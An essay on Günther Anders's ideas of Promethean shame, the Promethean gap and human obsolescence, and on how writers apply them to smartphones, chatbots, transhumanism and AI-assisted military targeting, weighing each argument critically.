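# Günther Anders's Promethean shame applied to artificial intelligence and automation

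## What Anders meant by shame, the gap and obsolescence

The philosopher Günther Anders coined the term "Promethean shame" for the embarrassment people feel at the high quality of the things they manufacture, and at having been born rather than made. The adjective refers to Prometheus, the Titan of Greek myth who stole fire from the gods for humankind and whom European poets had long treated as the emblem of human daring. A related idea, the Promethean gap, is the distance between what people can produce and what they can imagine, feel or answer for. A third, obsolescence, is the state of lagging behind one's own products. All three come from *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956), in English *The Obsolescence of the Human*, which Anders wrote when few people had ever seen a computer. Over the past decade other writers have used them to explain smart devices, chatbots, military AI and automated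 work.

Anders was born Günther Stern in Germany in 1902. He studied with Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger, married Hannah Arendt, and fled to Paris after the Reichstag fire of 1933. He lived in the United States from 1936 to 1950 and took odd jobs on the West Coast. Pollman's *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders* traces his account of shame partly to his experience as a worker there. He then settled in Vienna, where, according to Dawsey's *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (2026), he became known for criticizing mechanization and opposing nuclear weapons, and continued to do both until his death in 1992.

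### Promethean shame

The essay on shame opens with a diary in which Anders describes touring a new technology exhibition in California on 11 March 1942 with a companion he calls T., whom he soon found more interesting than the exhibits. Whenever one of the complicated machines started to work, T. "lowered his eyes and fell silent", in the English wording Pollman quotes. He also hid his hands behind his back, as if embarrassed to have brought such clumsy, outdated instruments among such machines. He said nothing during the whole tour and spoke again only long afterwards. Anders took the silence as evidence that T. was ashamed, since shame makes people hide.

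Anders infers a lot from the behaviour of one quiet man. T. never said he was ashamed, and he might have been quiet out of awe or boredom. Anders thought the behaviour unmistakable, but a reader who doubts it can still follow the account he builds on the scene of what such a shame would have to consist of.

The shame begins when people compare themselves with machines. When Anders read his diary entries aloud, he met the objection that people should feel proud of these machines because they made them. He replied that ninety-nine per cent of his contemporaries had not made them. Factory workers handled one fragment of the process and could find no trace of themselves in the result. Everyone else encountered the machine as merchandise that they could buy or could not afford. Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* (2026) reprints his description of someone seeing a computer at work for the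 first time. Instead of congratulating the human race, the onlooker mutters about what the machine can do, and it "half gives him the creeps and half puts him to shame".

On Anders's account, T. is ashamed because he has "deserted" to the camp of the devices and now judges himself by their standards of precision and reliability. He despises himself as the machines would if they were capable of it. Losing a comparison isn't enough to cause this shame, since a runner can lose to a car without feeling ashamed. Anders insisted that this was something new, and not another case of the old complaint that industrial society turns people into things, because T. is ashamed that he hasn't become a thing.

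Once people accept the machine's standard, their bodies fall short of it. Anders's example is an American air force instructor who told cadets that, measured against its tasks, the human being was a "faulty construction". Only someone who already thinks of people as equipment could say this, because nobody constructed them. Anders imagines the instructor arguing that machines are more adaptable than people, since designers constantly rebuild their devices while a rocket engineer's body is much the same as a cave dweller's. Trainers therefore tried to adapt the body. They put volunteers into low-pressure chambers, freezing rooms and centrifuges, found the limit of what a person could bear, drilled them until they were used to it, and then moved the limit a little further. Anders calls this "human engineering". He is troubled less by people altering themselves than by their using the device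 as the model.

This leads easily to the wish to have been made. A machine comes from a calculated design, whereas nobody calculates a person's conception and birth. T. wants to be a product because he thinks products are better, a humbler and stranger wish than that of the nineteenth century's self-made man, who wanted to owe his existence only to himself.

Products are also replaceable, and Anders tells another story about this. In a Californian hospital he visited a dying man who asked whether the doctors could preserve him, as one preserves fruit, and complained that they had no "spare men" in stock either. Unlike a burnt-out light bulb, he would have no identical successor. His last words were "Isn't it a shame?", and Anders offers the episode to show that the emotion in question really is shame. But in ordinary English the phrase means "what a pity", so it can't show this. Anders later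 concedes that it would be an exaggeration to say that everyone longs to exist in numerous copies. He still holds that people dislike being one-offs, and he thinks they crave photographs of themselves as a way of easing that dislike.

Familiar kinds of shame, such as sexual shame, arise between people, whereas Promethean shame arises between a person and a thing. Political Theology's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* treats this as the real novelty: someone can feel Promethean shame alone, unseen by any other human or by a god. The absence of an observer is also the basis of the most serious objection Anders faced. The objector says that people always feel shame before some authority whose gaze they fear, and that because machines have no eyes, "shame" here can only be a metaphor.

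Anders agrees that shame has two objects, the flaw and the authority before whom one feels it, but he thinks it is centrally a disturbed relation to oneself. The ashamed person meets something he has to recognise as himself but can't accept as himself ("it's me, and yet it isn't"). Because this contradiction is never resolved, the shame doesn't end. A worker who cannot keep up with an assembly line is in this position. While the work goes smoothly, he hardly notices himself. When he fails, as Pollman relates it, he is back with an "old residue of self" that is inept and has no idea what to do. His shame doesn't require the machine to look at him, because he already sees himself from its side.

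Anders's answer explains how someone could feel judged with no judge present, though a critic could still prefer to call the feeling a sense of inferiority, a term Anders also uses. His treatment of the evidence is less satisfying. To people who said they had never observed such shame, he replied that it usually has no witness because no other person is involved, and that people ashamed of their shame hide it behind indifference or cheek. That may be true, but if silence, indifference and cheek all count as signs of hidden shame, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against it.

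### The Promethean gap

The German word for the gap, *Gefälle*, means a slope or a drop, and some translators prefer "gradient" or "discrepancy". Anders defines the gap as human beings' daily growing failure to keep up with the world of their products. Marxists had already noticed one case, in which ideas lag behind economic conditions. He thought there were many more, and he names four: between making and imagining, between doing and feeling, between knowledge and conscience, and between the manufactured device and the human body.

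His main example is the hydrogen bomb, which was only a few years old when the book came out. Engineers could build it, but nobody could adequately imagine what it would do, which is the gap between making and imagining. Our feelings are inadequate too. In the translation Dawsey quotes, Anders writes, "We can bomb hundreds of thousands into the ground", but we can't sufficiently mourn them or feel remorse. Nobody grieves a hundred thousand times as hard for a hundred thousand people as for one. Anders doesn't work out the gap between knowledge and conscience in the same passage. Applied to the bomb, it would presumably describe an official who knows the casualty estimates and isn't troubled by them.

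Rockets illustrate the gap between device and body better than bombs do. A rocket might be able to reach another planet and still be useless for the trip, because the crew would not survive it. Anders thought this gap was the widest of the four. He pictured each person as a column of marchers moving at different speeds, with the body last and still in folk costume.

Anders also describes someone who tried to close the gap. American newspapers had reported on a bomber pilot who helped destroy cities without a second thought and, after the war, tried to feel what he had done. He couldn't, and he withdrew to a monastery. After he had spent a year there, the papers quoted him as saying, "I still don't get it." Anders treats him as the spokesman of the age, even though most people who did comparable things evidently didn't enter monasteries. In Anders's view, the others are just as unable to feel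 what they did, but they haven't noticed.

Anders attributes the gap to the different capacities of human faculties. People can produce with no obvious limit, but their imagination, feeling and sense of responsibility give out much sooner. More conscientious engineers would therefore fall short too. In a line Dawsey quotes, "nobody is immune", whatever their rank. Anders did think that people could train their imagination and feeling, and he made this a moral duty. Grelz (2025), in *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?*, translates his aim as bringing the capacity to imagine and feel into line with the capacity to act. But Anders allowed that modern products might exceed what people can imagine and feel, even with training.

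Grelz summarises Anders as saying that imagination ran ahead of what people could do in early civilizations, but that the order has since reversed. Anders described this reversal in a discussion paper he left with students after a seminar in Berlin in 1959. He published it the next year, and it later appeared in English as "Theses for the Atomic Age" and in Spanish as *Tesis para la Era Atómica*. In it he called modern people "inverted utopians" because they build a world they are unable to imagine, whereas ordinary utopians imagine a better world than they can build. One could blame the intentions of people who foresaw what their inventions would do and went ahead regardless, but Anders is worried about people with decent intentions who have no idea what they are part of.

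### Obsolescence

Normally things become obsolete, as a typewriter does when people no longer have a use for it. Another essay from Political Theology points out that this makes the book's title odd. If usefulness to people determines what is obsolete, then people themselves can be obsolete only in a world that has stopped using that standard. Anders's own word, *Antiquiertheit*, is closer to "antiquatedness", and the choice of English term is disputed. Both the German and the English convey the idea of falling behind, which Anders illustrates by describing people loitering among their own devices like bewildered dinosaurs.

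The three ideas fit together roughly as follows. The gap is that production runs ahead of the people who do the producing. Anyone who takes the products as the standard will see those people as obsolete, and anyone who applies that verdict to himself will feel ashamed. Anders does not accept the verdict of obsolescence. He says outright that he won't hold up the pace of production as an example for people to follow, and when he calls the body obsolete, he is describing how it looks by the standard of machines. Elsewhere he uses the word to give his own view. In a later work that Grelz quotes, he declares all existing religious and philosophical ethics obsolete after Auschwitz and Hiroshima, meaning that they are no longer up to their task.

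Shame and the gap can also occur separately. Shame exists only if someone feels it, whereas the gap does the most damage when nobody feels anything. An engineer may be proud of a weapon whose effects he can't imagine, so the gap is there without shame. A bookkeeper may feel shame without the gap, because he feels slow and stupid next to a calculating machine that will never hurt anyone.

Promethean shame and the gap also call for opposite responses. A person who feels Promethean shame tries to catch up with the machine by becoming more like it, which Anders regards as self-abasement. A person who recognises the gap ought to catch up by enlarging imagination and conscience until they are equal to what the machine does. The two responses are easy to confuse because both are attempts to catch up, so anyone who uses one idea to support the other has to specify which kind of catching up they mean.

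### Anders in English

For decades, most of this was inaccessible to readers without German. Some of the anti-nuclear writings appeared in English early on, but Fuchs (2017), in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, still attributed Anders's obscurity to the lack of translations. Christopher John Müller has done much to change this, beginning with his translation of the essay on Promethean shame for his 2016 book *Prometheanism*. In 2019, a special issue of the journal *Thesis Eleven*, which Müller and Mellor (2019) introduced in *Utopia Inverted*, included another new translation and an article by the political theorist Elke Schwarz that applied Anders to AI. The University of Minnesota Press published Müller's translation of the whole first volume in December 2025, as Progressive Geographies' *Günther Anders, The Obsolescence of the Human* (2025) had announced that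 May. In 2026, Political Theology ran a symposium on the book and noted that only a small fraction of Anders's writing had been translated into English. An unofficial English version of the second volume, from 1980, is available on the site libcom as *The Obsolescence of Man, Volume II*.

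## Feeling inferior to smart devices and chatbots

### Müller's *Prometheanism*

Anders died before most people owned a mobile phone, but Müller's *Prometheanism* (2016) extends his account of shame to later "smart" machines. The book consists of an annotated translation of the essay "On Promethean Shame" and several essays by Müller that apply it to digital technology. Müller shares some of Anders's taste for overstatement, as in the chapter title "Your smartphone is an atom bomb".

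Müller uses "Prometheanism" to describe hubris and humiliation that go together, though the word often refers to an enthusiasm for mastering nature through technology. Anders wrote that the atom bomb had turned people into the first Titans and also into the first dwarfs, because they were now mortal as a species as well as individually. Müller thinks complex machines in general have a similar effect, in that the more people can do with them, the more limited and expendable each person looks beside them.

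Müller's evidence comes from minor everyday upsets. Someone whose phone has lost its signal, or whose battery is nearly flat, can feel disoriented, as if he were naked or had lost a hand. Müller infers that the phone has become part of its owner's self-image. The owner thought of himself as someone who can always find his way home, and now discovers that he needs the phone to do it. He had mistaken an ability he got from the device for one of his own, and had handed over many decisions without noticing.

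Anders held that complex devices "appear to be less than they are". A phone looks like a slab of glass, and its owner can't see from it how software selects what he reads or who will end up with his data. Müller adds that the more smoothly a device runs, the less reason anyone has to examine it. He thinks this is why people saw only ordinary gadgets and there was never a referendum on artificial intelligence.

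This also explains the comparison with the bomb, which is about control rather than destructive power. Anders regarded the bomb as a typical complex machine because it involves everybody merely by existing, while very few people control it. Müller sees the same arrangement in the smartphone, which connects its users but leaves the power with manufacturers and service providers.

The argument about inferiority builds on this dependence. As devices get more capable, people look embarrassingly limited beside them and lose confidence. Someone who feels slow compared with a navigation app has little reason to practise reading maps, so by next year he will be slower, and the unflattering comparison will have become accurate.

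The phone example supports only part of this. It shows that people depend on their phones, but not that they feel inferior to them. Someone who breaks his glasses is also helpless, and he doesn't feel inferior to the glasses. Anders described a good kind of dependence. A violinist makes the violin into something like a new organ and can express more with her body, whereas a factory worker has to adapt his body to the machine. A violinist who lost her violin might well feel that she had lost a hand. To show that phone owners resemble the factory worker, Müller needs cases of people changing themselves to suit the device. Self-tracking, which he also discusses, is a better example, at least when people start to judge a walk by the number of steps.

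### The wish to be upgraded

Transhumanism is the project of redesigning human beings, for instance to make them live longer or think faster. Müller gives it a chapter, in keeping with his general reading of Anders. He thinks people make fetishes of their gadgets because gadgets let them imagine themselves as machines, which have a definite purpose and can be repaired and improved. He also thinks they hope to escape the lottery of birth. Political Theology similarly updates Anders's vocabulary, saying that the person who once wished to be repairable and replaceable now wishes to be "upgradable". The Hannah Arendt Center's *Martin Heidegger and Günther Anders on Technology* (2019) also discusses transhumanism and the futurist Ray Kurzweil alongside the shame of having been born. If these writers are right, the transhumanist project grows out of Promethean shame.

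A transhumanist could reply that she wants to prevent dementia because it is terrible, and that she has never felt embarrassed in front of a computer. Anders can't object that her methods are artificial, because he believed that artificiality is part of human nature and that people have always needed it. He objects to judging people by the standard of machines. That objection applies to someone who wants a better memory to keep up with software, but it doesn't obviously apply to someone who wants to go on recognising her children.

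But the same drug might serve both of them, and then Anders offers little guidance on whether anyone should develop it. A 2026 review in Public Discourse makes a similar objection. The reviewer thinks Anders lacks an account of human nature that would distinguish innovations that improve human life from those that subvert it, and that his appeal to moral feeling is too vague to replace one. The reviewer recommends Christian metaphysics as the remedy, but readers can reject that remedy and still agree that Anders's account is missing something.

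### Chatbots as the standard

People can compare themselves with a chatbot more directly than with a phone, because a chatbot writes and explains things, which they had thought of as human work. Elke Schwarz's *Günther Anders in Silicon Valley* (2019) applied Promethean shame to AI before chatbots were common, though much of the article is about moral atrophy, the weakening of moral judgement when people leave decisions to machines.

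Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism*, from the 2026 symposium on Anders, argues that AI in general makes people feel inferior. People now use AI systems to summarise texts, sort job applications, draft laws and stand in for therapists. As they do, they come to value speed, scale and efficiency, in which no human being can keep up. A therapist who sees six patients a day looks slow by this standard, which ignores what the patients need. People become obsolete in what the essay calls a philosophical sense. They still exist, but they adopt the machine's way of working and begin to find their own capacities archaic, including the capacity to take responsibility. The essay also suggests that shame may have been the motive for building a thinking machine. That would make shame a cause of AI as well as an effect, but the essay offers this only as a "perhaps" and gives no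 evidence.

Another contribution to the symposium, Political Theology Network's *Günther Anders as Prophet*, is about large language models, the AI systems trained on vast amounts of text that run today's chatbots. People have often pictured the mind as one of their own inventions. The ancients compared it to a wax tablet, the early moderns to a blank slate, and Freud to a steam engine. Now they compare it to a language model, which has a store of data for a memory, processes data in place of reasoning, and predicts. The trouble starts when people forget that this is a comparison and treat the model as the standard of thought, so that human thinking looks like a poor imitation. The essay's parallel is the intelligence test, which people came to treat as the definition of intelligence. (Anders would have had views on this, since his father, the psychologist William Stern, was known for his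 work on the intelligence quotient.)

The history partly undermines the conclusion, though. The mind was also compared to wax tablets and, in Freud's time, to steam engines, but as far as anyone knows, neither made people feel ashamed or envious. A technology used as a metaphor for the mind becomes a rival only when it can do mental work. So the argument has to rest on how well language models perform, and their use as metaphors adds less than the essay suggests.

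The philosopher Babette Babich (2024) uses Anders to think about surveillance and AI ethics. She treats Promethean shame as a technological form of *ressentiment*, the grudge that people who feel inferior bear against whatever makes them feel so. She starts from Anders's observation that people adapt themselves to their technology and not the other way round. Anders had argued that the Nazis needed mass gatherings to manipulate the population, whereas people today manipulate themselves. Babich points out that they do it in their own time, on devices and subscriptions they pay for, and so provide the means for their own surveillance. Her point usefully corrects the idea that companies and governments only surveil people against their will. But shame need not explain why people are willing, since many let an app track them because the app is useful or because refusing is a nuisance.

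The technology writer Nicholas Carr comes closer to what a chatbot user might report. In a 2026 essay that Desperado Philosophy excerpts, he cites Anders's sketch of an onlooker who feels uneasy in front of a computer and calls it one of the more perceptive descriptions of people confronting generative AI. He combines it with Hannah Arendt's idea of *homo faber*, the human being as a maker of things that outlast him. Carr argues that with AI the tool has become a maker, and that this takes away people's pride in what they make. In his view, anyone who uses AI to "write" or "compose" something will know that he is a fraud, even if he won't admit it. People who never use AI are affected too. After a publisher cancelled the novel *Shy Girl* because its prose seemed AI-generated, the thriller writer Andrea Bartz said she was bracing for readers to ask whether she had really written her own books.

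Carr describes something real, but much of it isn't Promethean shame. Bartz worries about what her readers will think, and Carr's fraud is ashamed of passing off work as his own. Promethean shame requires neither an audience nor wrongdoing. Anders's companion at the technology exhibition in 1942 hadn't deceived anyone, and nobody had accused him of it.

### Why people aren't simply proud

Carr explains why people aren't proud of AI, even though people built it, by repeating Anders's point that most people had no part in making such things and encounter them only as merchandise. In the longer history Carr gives, makers once took pride in their work and everyone else shared that pride, until industrial machinery took over so much of design and manufacture that products no longer seemed to come from human beings.

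This does not fully explain why pride is missing, because people are often proud of things they had no part in. Many people who watched the Moon landing in 1969 were proud of it, though hardly any of them had worked on it. Anders's remark about merchandise may be the stronger part of his answer. Nobody was trying to sell the television audience a Saturn rocket, whereas companies do sell chatbots, often by telling customers how much they would struggle without one.

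Language models raise a further difficulty for Anders. His claim that ninety-nine per cent of people contributed nothing to the machines around them is much less convincing here, because developers train the models on writing by a large number of people, including some who were only answering a stranger's question about plumbing.

Anders has a reply, however. Factory workers also contributed to the finished product, but he argued that they couldn't see themselves in it. Neither can the amateur plumber, whose answer is one of an enormous number and can't be traced in anything the chatbot produces. Unlike the factory worker, he also didn't know he was helping to make a machine. So Anders can accept that the plumber contributed and still deny that the plumber experienced contributing, which pride probably requires.

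The plumber contributed language, however, and Anders noted that nobody owns a language, while somebody always owns the information that travels through communication networks. A company that trains a model on public writing turns this shared language into something it can charge for. People who recognise human turns of phrase in a chatbot's output might reasonably be proud of the species or annoyed with the company, but neither reaction gives them a reason to be embarrassed at having been born.

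People may be able to feel pride and shame at the same time. In Public Discourse's reading of Anders, people are ashamed because their own genius has made them look puny. Someone could admire what engineers have achieved and still feel small beside it. If so, evidence that people are proud of AI wouldn't refute Anders, though it would make his claim that pride is out of place look too strong.

### Whether the machines are really better

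Some writers who apply Anders to AI doubt that people have much to feel inferior to. *Günther Anders as Prophet* puts "think" in quotation marks when describing language models, and adds "or so the story goes" to the claim that they do it better than people. Müller finds a related point in Anders's essay, that people tend to cover for the inadequacies of machines and so make them look more capable than they are. For example, an office worker might quietly correct a chatbot's mistakes and then tell his colleagues how good it is.

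Such doubts are reasonable about particular products, but they don't work as a general answer. *Technological Totalitarianism* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as hoping that powerful AI would prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. People can argue about the novels, but whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on whether the machine that wrote it really thinks.

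Anders's argument requires that people measure their own worth by the machine's strengths. The machine doesn't strictly have to be better, since people could be ashamed before a machine they overrate. Real superiority isn't enough to cause shame either, as the runner who loses to a car without feeling ashamed shows. Whether AI is actually better matters mainly for what one should say to people who feel this shame. If its superiority is only a marketing claim, it helps to point this out. If it is real, they need a reason to think that a person's worth never depended on winning the comparison, and the phrase "or so the story goes" doesn't give them one.

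Mathematics also shows a limit of Anders's account. He says that the ashamed person has deserted to the machines and adopted their standards. But mathematicians wanted proofs long before any machine could produce them. A mathematician who sees AI settle the problem she has worked on for twenty years has lost by her own standard, so she has not deserted. She may feel inferior, much as she would if a brilliant colleague had solved it first, without wishing she had been manufactured. The therapist fits Anders's account better, because in therapy speed and scale displace an older idea of good work.

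### Whether anyone feels the shame

The clearest evidence about embarrassment and AI concerns how people expect others to judge them for using it. In *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (2025), Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll report four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants. They found that people who use AI at work expect others to think them less competent and less motivated, and that this expectation is correct. Participants who imagined using an AI tool were also less willing to tell managers and colleagues about it than those who imagined using a conventional tool.

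This is good evidence that people have a motive to hide their use of AI, but weak evidence for Promethean shame, since the participants worried about looking lazy or incompetent to other people. They weren't comparing themselves with the tool, and nothing in the result suggests they wished to be more like it.

One anecdote fits Anders's account even less well. As Farsight reports, the journalist Laurie Clarke admitted in Slate in August 2025 that she had considered leaving typos in her articles so that nobody would think AI had written them. Anders's companion hid his hands because they were clumsy, whereas Clarke was tempted to display her clumsiness. One journalist proves very little, but where readers value signs of a human author, mistakes can count in a writer's favor and the machine's polish stops being the standard, which Anders didn't allow for.

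Nobody seems to have tested Anders's own claim that people feel ashamed before machines even when no one is watching. Researchers could have people do a task alone and anonymously, show some of them a better result by an AI and others a better result by a person, and then measure shame separately from envy, guilt and fear of losing a job. If Anders is right, some shame should remain when participants have cheated nobody and know that nobody will see their work. It should be strongest in those who already judge themselves by speed and precision. Participants should also express some wish to be more like the machine, since otherwise the result would show only that people dislike losing.

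Anders would probably not have waited for the experiment. He admitted that he exaggerated, but he compared his method to microscopy. Enlarging a virus a million times, he suggested, doesn't exaggerate the danger but makes it visible for the first time. *Günther Anders as Prophet* defends him on similar grounds. A prophet senses that something is wrong before anyone can state it precisely, and people recognise him as a prophet only long afterwards. This may be true of Anders. But many other alarmists were dismissed, turned out to be wrong, and are no longer written about, so early dismissal is not evidence of insight.

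A more basic weakness of the microscope comparison is that Anders's readers can't tell how much he has exaggerated a thing, or whether it was there at all, whereas a biologist knows the magnification and a colleague can confirm with another microscope that the virus is there. In the essay on shame, Anders describes jazz dancing as an enthusiastic pantomime in which the body re-enacts its own defeat by the machine. Many dancers would not describe it that way, and Müller leaves this part out when he develops his own argument. Public Discourse makes a similar objection to Anders's claim that women who wear make-up turn themselves into commodities, since a woman may just want to look attractive to someone she loves. In both cases Anders used the same method that produced his account of shame, and he could not tell from it that he was wrong.

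The exaggerations are best read as suggestions about where to look. Anders comes close to saying this when he compares imagination to a telescope, which gives the eye a proper chance to see without replacing it. Readers who doubt Müller's phone example can test it the next time their battery dies by noticing whether they feel inferior to the phone or only stranded without it.

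## Handing decisions to machines, in war and elsewhere

### MacArthur and the "electronic brain"

Anders thought that people would hand over decisions to machines as well as labour. One of his examples, as Political Theology retells it, was Douglas MacArthur, a celebrated American commander of the Second World War. During the Korean War, MacArthur's superiors took strategic decisions away from him and gave them to an "electronic brain" that was supposed to calculate the right course from all the data. Anders adds that this meant all the data anyone could feed into it.

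He bases an objection on that qualification. A computer can take into account only what someone can enter. *Silicon Valley Goes to War* (Schwarz, 2021) quotes Anders as saying that the destruction of human life or of whole countries then has to count as "profit and loss figures". A staff officer can enter the number of houses an attack will destroy, but has no obvious way to enter what losing them will mean to the survivors, so the calculation omits it even though nobody decided it was unimportant.

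Anders also objects to what happens to people when they let computers decide for them. He calls such computers oracles and automatic consciences, which take over responsibility while the human being washes his hands of it, "partly thankful, partly triumphant" (translated in *The obsolescence of politics*, Nosthoff and Maschewski 2019). What one ought to do becomes the "correct" move, as in chess, and what is forbidden becomes merely "incorrect", a mistake that calls for no moral regret.

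The MacArthur story is doubtful. President Truman dismissed MacArthur in April 1951 after an open quarrel about policy. When China entered the war in late 1950, MacArthur told Washington that the situation was now beyond what a field commander could decide. He then pressed for measures against China that Truman's government feared would widen the war. That quarrel is enough to explain his dismissal, and there seems to be no record of a computer overruling him apart from Anders's account and later retellings. The phrase "electronic brain" was current, as Science News' *Electronic “Brain” Joins U. S. Army in February* (1952) shows, but that headline appeared nine months after MacArthur had gone. Perhaps someone ran calculations about the war and Anders read an excited newspaper report about them. His objections don't depend on the story, but it can't serve as evidence that armies had begun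 to obey computers in the 1950s.

Anders's objection about data now holds only in part. He had in mind machines that worked with figures, but a language model can also process prose and photographs. An officer could now enter a letter from a village schoolteacher along with the casualty estimate. The model can still use only what people have recorded and chosen to enter, so someone must write the letter and someone else must consider it worth including.

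### How moral skill might decay

Schwarz develops the remark about hand-washing into an argument about how people change. In *Günther Anders in Silicon Valley* (2019), she used Anders to warn that the human capacity for responsibility could atrophy, and in the 2021 paper she applies the warning to weapons. She starts from Promethean shame, arguing that people who feel inferior to the machine are inclined to look to it for authority and absolution when they face a hard decision. They are also inclined to do so because it is convenient.

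People who defer to machines for long enough begin to adopt the machines' standards. Anders's word for this is *mitmaschinell*, "co-machinistic", which he used in an open letter to Klaus Eichmann, whose father Adolf had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Anders argued that machines run on a principle of maximum performance, which spreads to whatever and whoever is connected to them. Schwarz argues that an operator working among screens comes to treat speed and optimisation as marks of good ethical reasoning. She gives the everyday example of the red symbol on her messaging app, which she comes to anticipate over time, so that being ready to react becomes normal.

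The last step is moral atrophy. Schwarz regards moral judgement as a skill that people lose if they don't practise it. Someone who only confirms what a system proposes no longer has to notice that a case is troubling, work out why, and live with having chosen. They are then out of practice when the system gets a case wrong and they need to judge it themselves.

The best-supported part of Schwarz's argument is that people defer to machines. She cites work by the engineer Missy Cummings on automation bias, the tendency to ignore or not look for information that contradicts a computer's answer. Cummings found that time pressure can make this bias worse, and she lists loss of skill among the possible drawbacks of decision-support systems. But automation bias doesn't require shame. People may accept a computer's answer because it is usually right, or because they have half a minute to decide.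 It is plausible that operators could lose moral skill as well as operating skill, but Schwarz cites no study that followed their moral judgement over time. She also acknowledges that most research on how interfaces shape behaviour concerns commercial products. Her argument would be almost as strong if it began with deference and left out shame.

Schwarz is especially critical of software that would do part of the judging. Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam proposed an "ethical governor" that checks a planned strike against the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement, then shows the operator whether it permits firing. Two operators together can override it. Schwarz objects that the governor could not catch a mistake in its own inputs, for instance if the system took a soldier who was laying down his weapon for a legitimate target. The operator, who is formally responsible, would see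 little more than boxes on a screen.

However, a soldier without a governor can also misread a surrender, and a warning before he fires on a protected building is useful. The governor becomes a problem when operators take permission to fire as proof that firing is right, which is the confusion Anders described with his chess comparison.

Schwarz sees a similar risk in civilian engineering. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment from MIT, people in 233 countries and territories made almost 40 million choices about whom a driverless car should kill in an unavoidable crash. The researchers did not ask policymakers to follow the results, but Schwarz reasonably fears that people will confuse what most participants prefer with what is right. Still, somebody has to decide how the car will behave before it goes on the road, because there will be no driver to make the choice in a crash.

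Schwarz's remedy is to train the moral imagination, as Anders had called for. Political Theology compares such training to the spiritual exercises of Ignatius of Loyola, the soldier who founded the Jesuits. Schwarz makes it more practical by drawing on David Whetham, who writes on military ethics and argues that soldiers find it easier to do the right thing if they have already worked through a similar problem. This effect is sometimes called "ethical muscle memory". On this model, officers would rehearse cases that have no clear answer and practise taking responsibility for their choices.

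Nosthoff and Maschewski, who write mainly about government by algorithm, report that Anders grew more sceptical of moral imagination, and they think it will struggle to keep up with AI. Imagining consequences also takes time, which armies buy these systems to save. An officer with a few seconds per decision can't use even a well-trained imagination, so someone has to slow the work down as well.

### Eatherly and systematic killing

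Anders did find one airman, Claude Eatherly, who felt a great deal about what he had done. Eatherly had piloted an aircraft that supported the bombing of Hiroshima, and he later became a psychiatric patient. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) begins with the letter Anders sent him in June 1959. Anders wrote that people could now take part "like screws in a machine" in actions whose effects they could not see or imagine, and which they would not approve if they could. He thought almost anyone might end up in Eatherly's position, guilty of something enormous without having intended it.

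Unlike the bomber pilot who withdrew to a monastery, Eatherly doesn't easily fit the idea of the Promethean gap, because he felt intense guilt although his role was relatively minor. Anders could reply that no amount of feeling would be adequate to Hiroshima. Still, Eatherly's case shows that people can feel responsible for a large operation in which they played only a small part.

Renic and Schwarz use the letter to introduce an argument about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human choosing each one. Defenders of these weapons hope that machines free of fear and anger will commit fewer atrocities. Renic and Schwarz answer that people have also killed coldly on an enormous scale. To explain how ordinary people come to take part, they cite the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 identified authorization, routinization and dehumanization as processes that weaken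 moral restraint.

Authorization means that someone in authority approves the violence, so participants stop treating the decision as their own. Renic and Schwarz think a computer's apparent superiority can have the same effect, even on a senior officer. Routinization breaks the killing into small procedures and leaves few moments when anyone would ask whether to go on. Dehumanization puts the victims outside moral concern, and software that represents people only as patterns in data encourages it. Kelman thought dehumanization damaged the perpetrators too, because they stopped acting on their own values.

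Renic and Schwarz support this with historical examples. During the Vietnam War, US defence secretary Robert McNamara relied heavily on numbers, and the "body count" became a measure of success that rewarded killing anyone who might be an enemy. According to an intelligence source, analysts in the American drone programme stopped using a target's name and thought of him as a "selector". Renic and Schwarz also discuss the Nazi camps, but deny that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to genocide.

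Renic and Schwarz's cases are a good argument against organising killing around numbers, but they show less clearly that autonomy makes matters worse, since the Vietnam body count corrupted people's judgement without any autonomous weapons. The drone evidence is also mixed. In a note, Renic and Schwarz acknowledge many accounts of drone strikes as intimate and psychologically straining, and they place the dehumanisation mainly at the level of policy. Someone who has watched a man through a camera for weeks may know him better than an artillery crew knows its targets, so distance alone doesn't produce the gap between doing and feeling. Renic and Schwarz take their opening scene and the word "technification" from Anders, but most of their explanation comes from Kelman.

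### Eighty targets an hour

Project Maven, an American military programme whose software sifts large amounts of data and proposes targets, illustrates routinization. A human being still signs off on the targets, but can approve as many as 80 in an hour, according to a February 2024 Bloomberg report cited in a 2025 article by Schwarz and Renic. That rate allows an average of 45 seconds for each target.

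In those 45 seconds he has to look at the target, read whatever information comes with it, consider who else may be nearby, and decide. All four forms of the gap could appear here. He can set 80 attacks in motion in an hour, but he probably can't picture 80 places. The next target arrives before he has had time to feel anything about the last one. If the screen shows an estimate of civilian deaths, he may understand the number without it troubling his conscience. The software can also propose targets faster than his eyes and brain can process them.

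On Anders's account, more time would not have helped the engineers picture what the hydrogen bomb would do. One strike on the operator's list, by contrast, might kill two or three people. He could imagine that quite well if he had longer than 45 seconds, and somebody could give him that time.

The pace also makes mistakes harder to catch. If the software were right 95 per cent of the time, a hypothetical figure, four of the 80 targets would be wrong, and he would have to pick them out from 76 correct ones that looked just as official. Because of automation bias, he would probably miss some of them.

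Eighty is a maximum, though, and 45 seconds is an average, so an officer might spend five seconds on a tank in an open field and several minutes on a house. Analysts and lawyers may have examined the target before he saw it. The figure doesn't show how many approvals were mistaken or how long officers took before they had the software. It also doesn't show that he feels inferior to the software, or that his moral judgement has got worse since he started using it. Researchers could test his judgement by putting unlawful targets into a training exercise and counting how many he rejects at different speeds, first when he is new to the system and again after a year.

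### Whether human judgement is the problem

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued in 2023 that where compliance with the laws of war is concerned, "humans are the problem, not the solution". As Schwarz and Renic report his argument, soldiers suffer from overconfidence, confirmation bias, stereotyping and much else, and training does little to correct this in complex situations. Heller rejects moral objections that would forbid autonomous weapons even if they killed fewer civilians. He also denies that such a weapon decides anything, because people determine what kinds of target it may attack. Militaries have long had weapons of this sort, such as a naval mine that launches a homing torpedo.

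Heller's case deserves serious attention. Renic and Schwarz themselves note that human misidentification led to close to half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan. A family that lost someone that way has little reason to value human judgement for its own sake.

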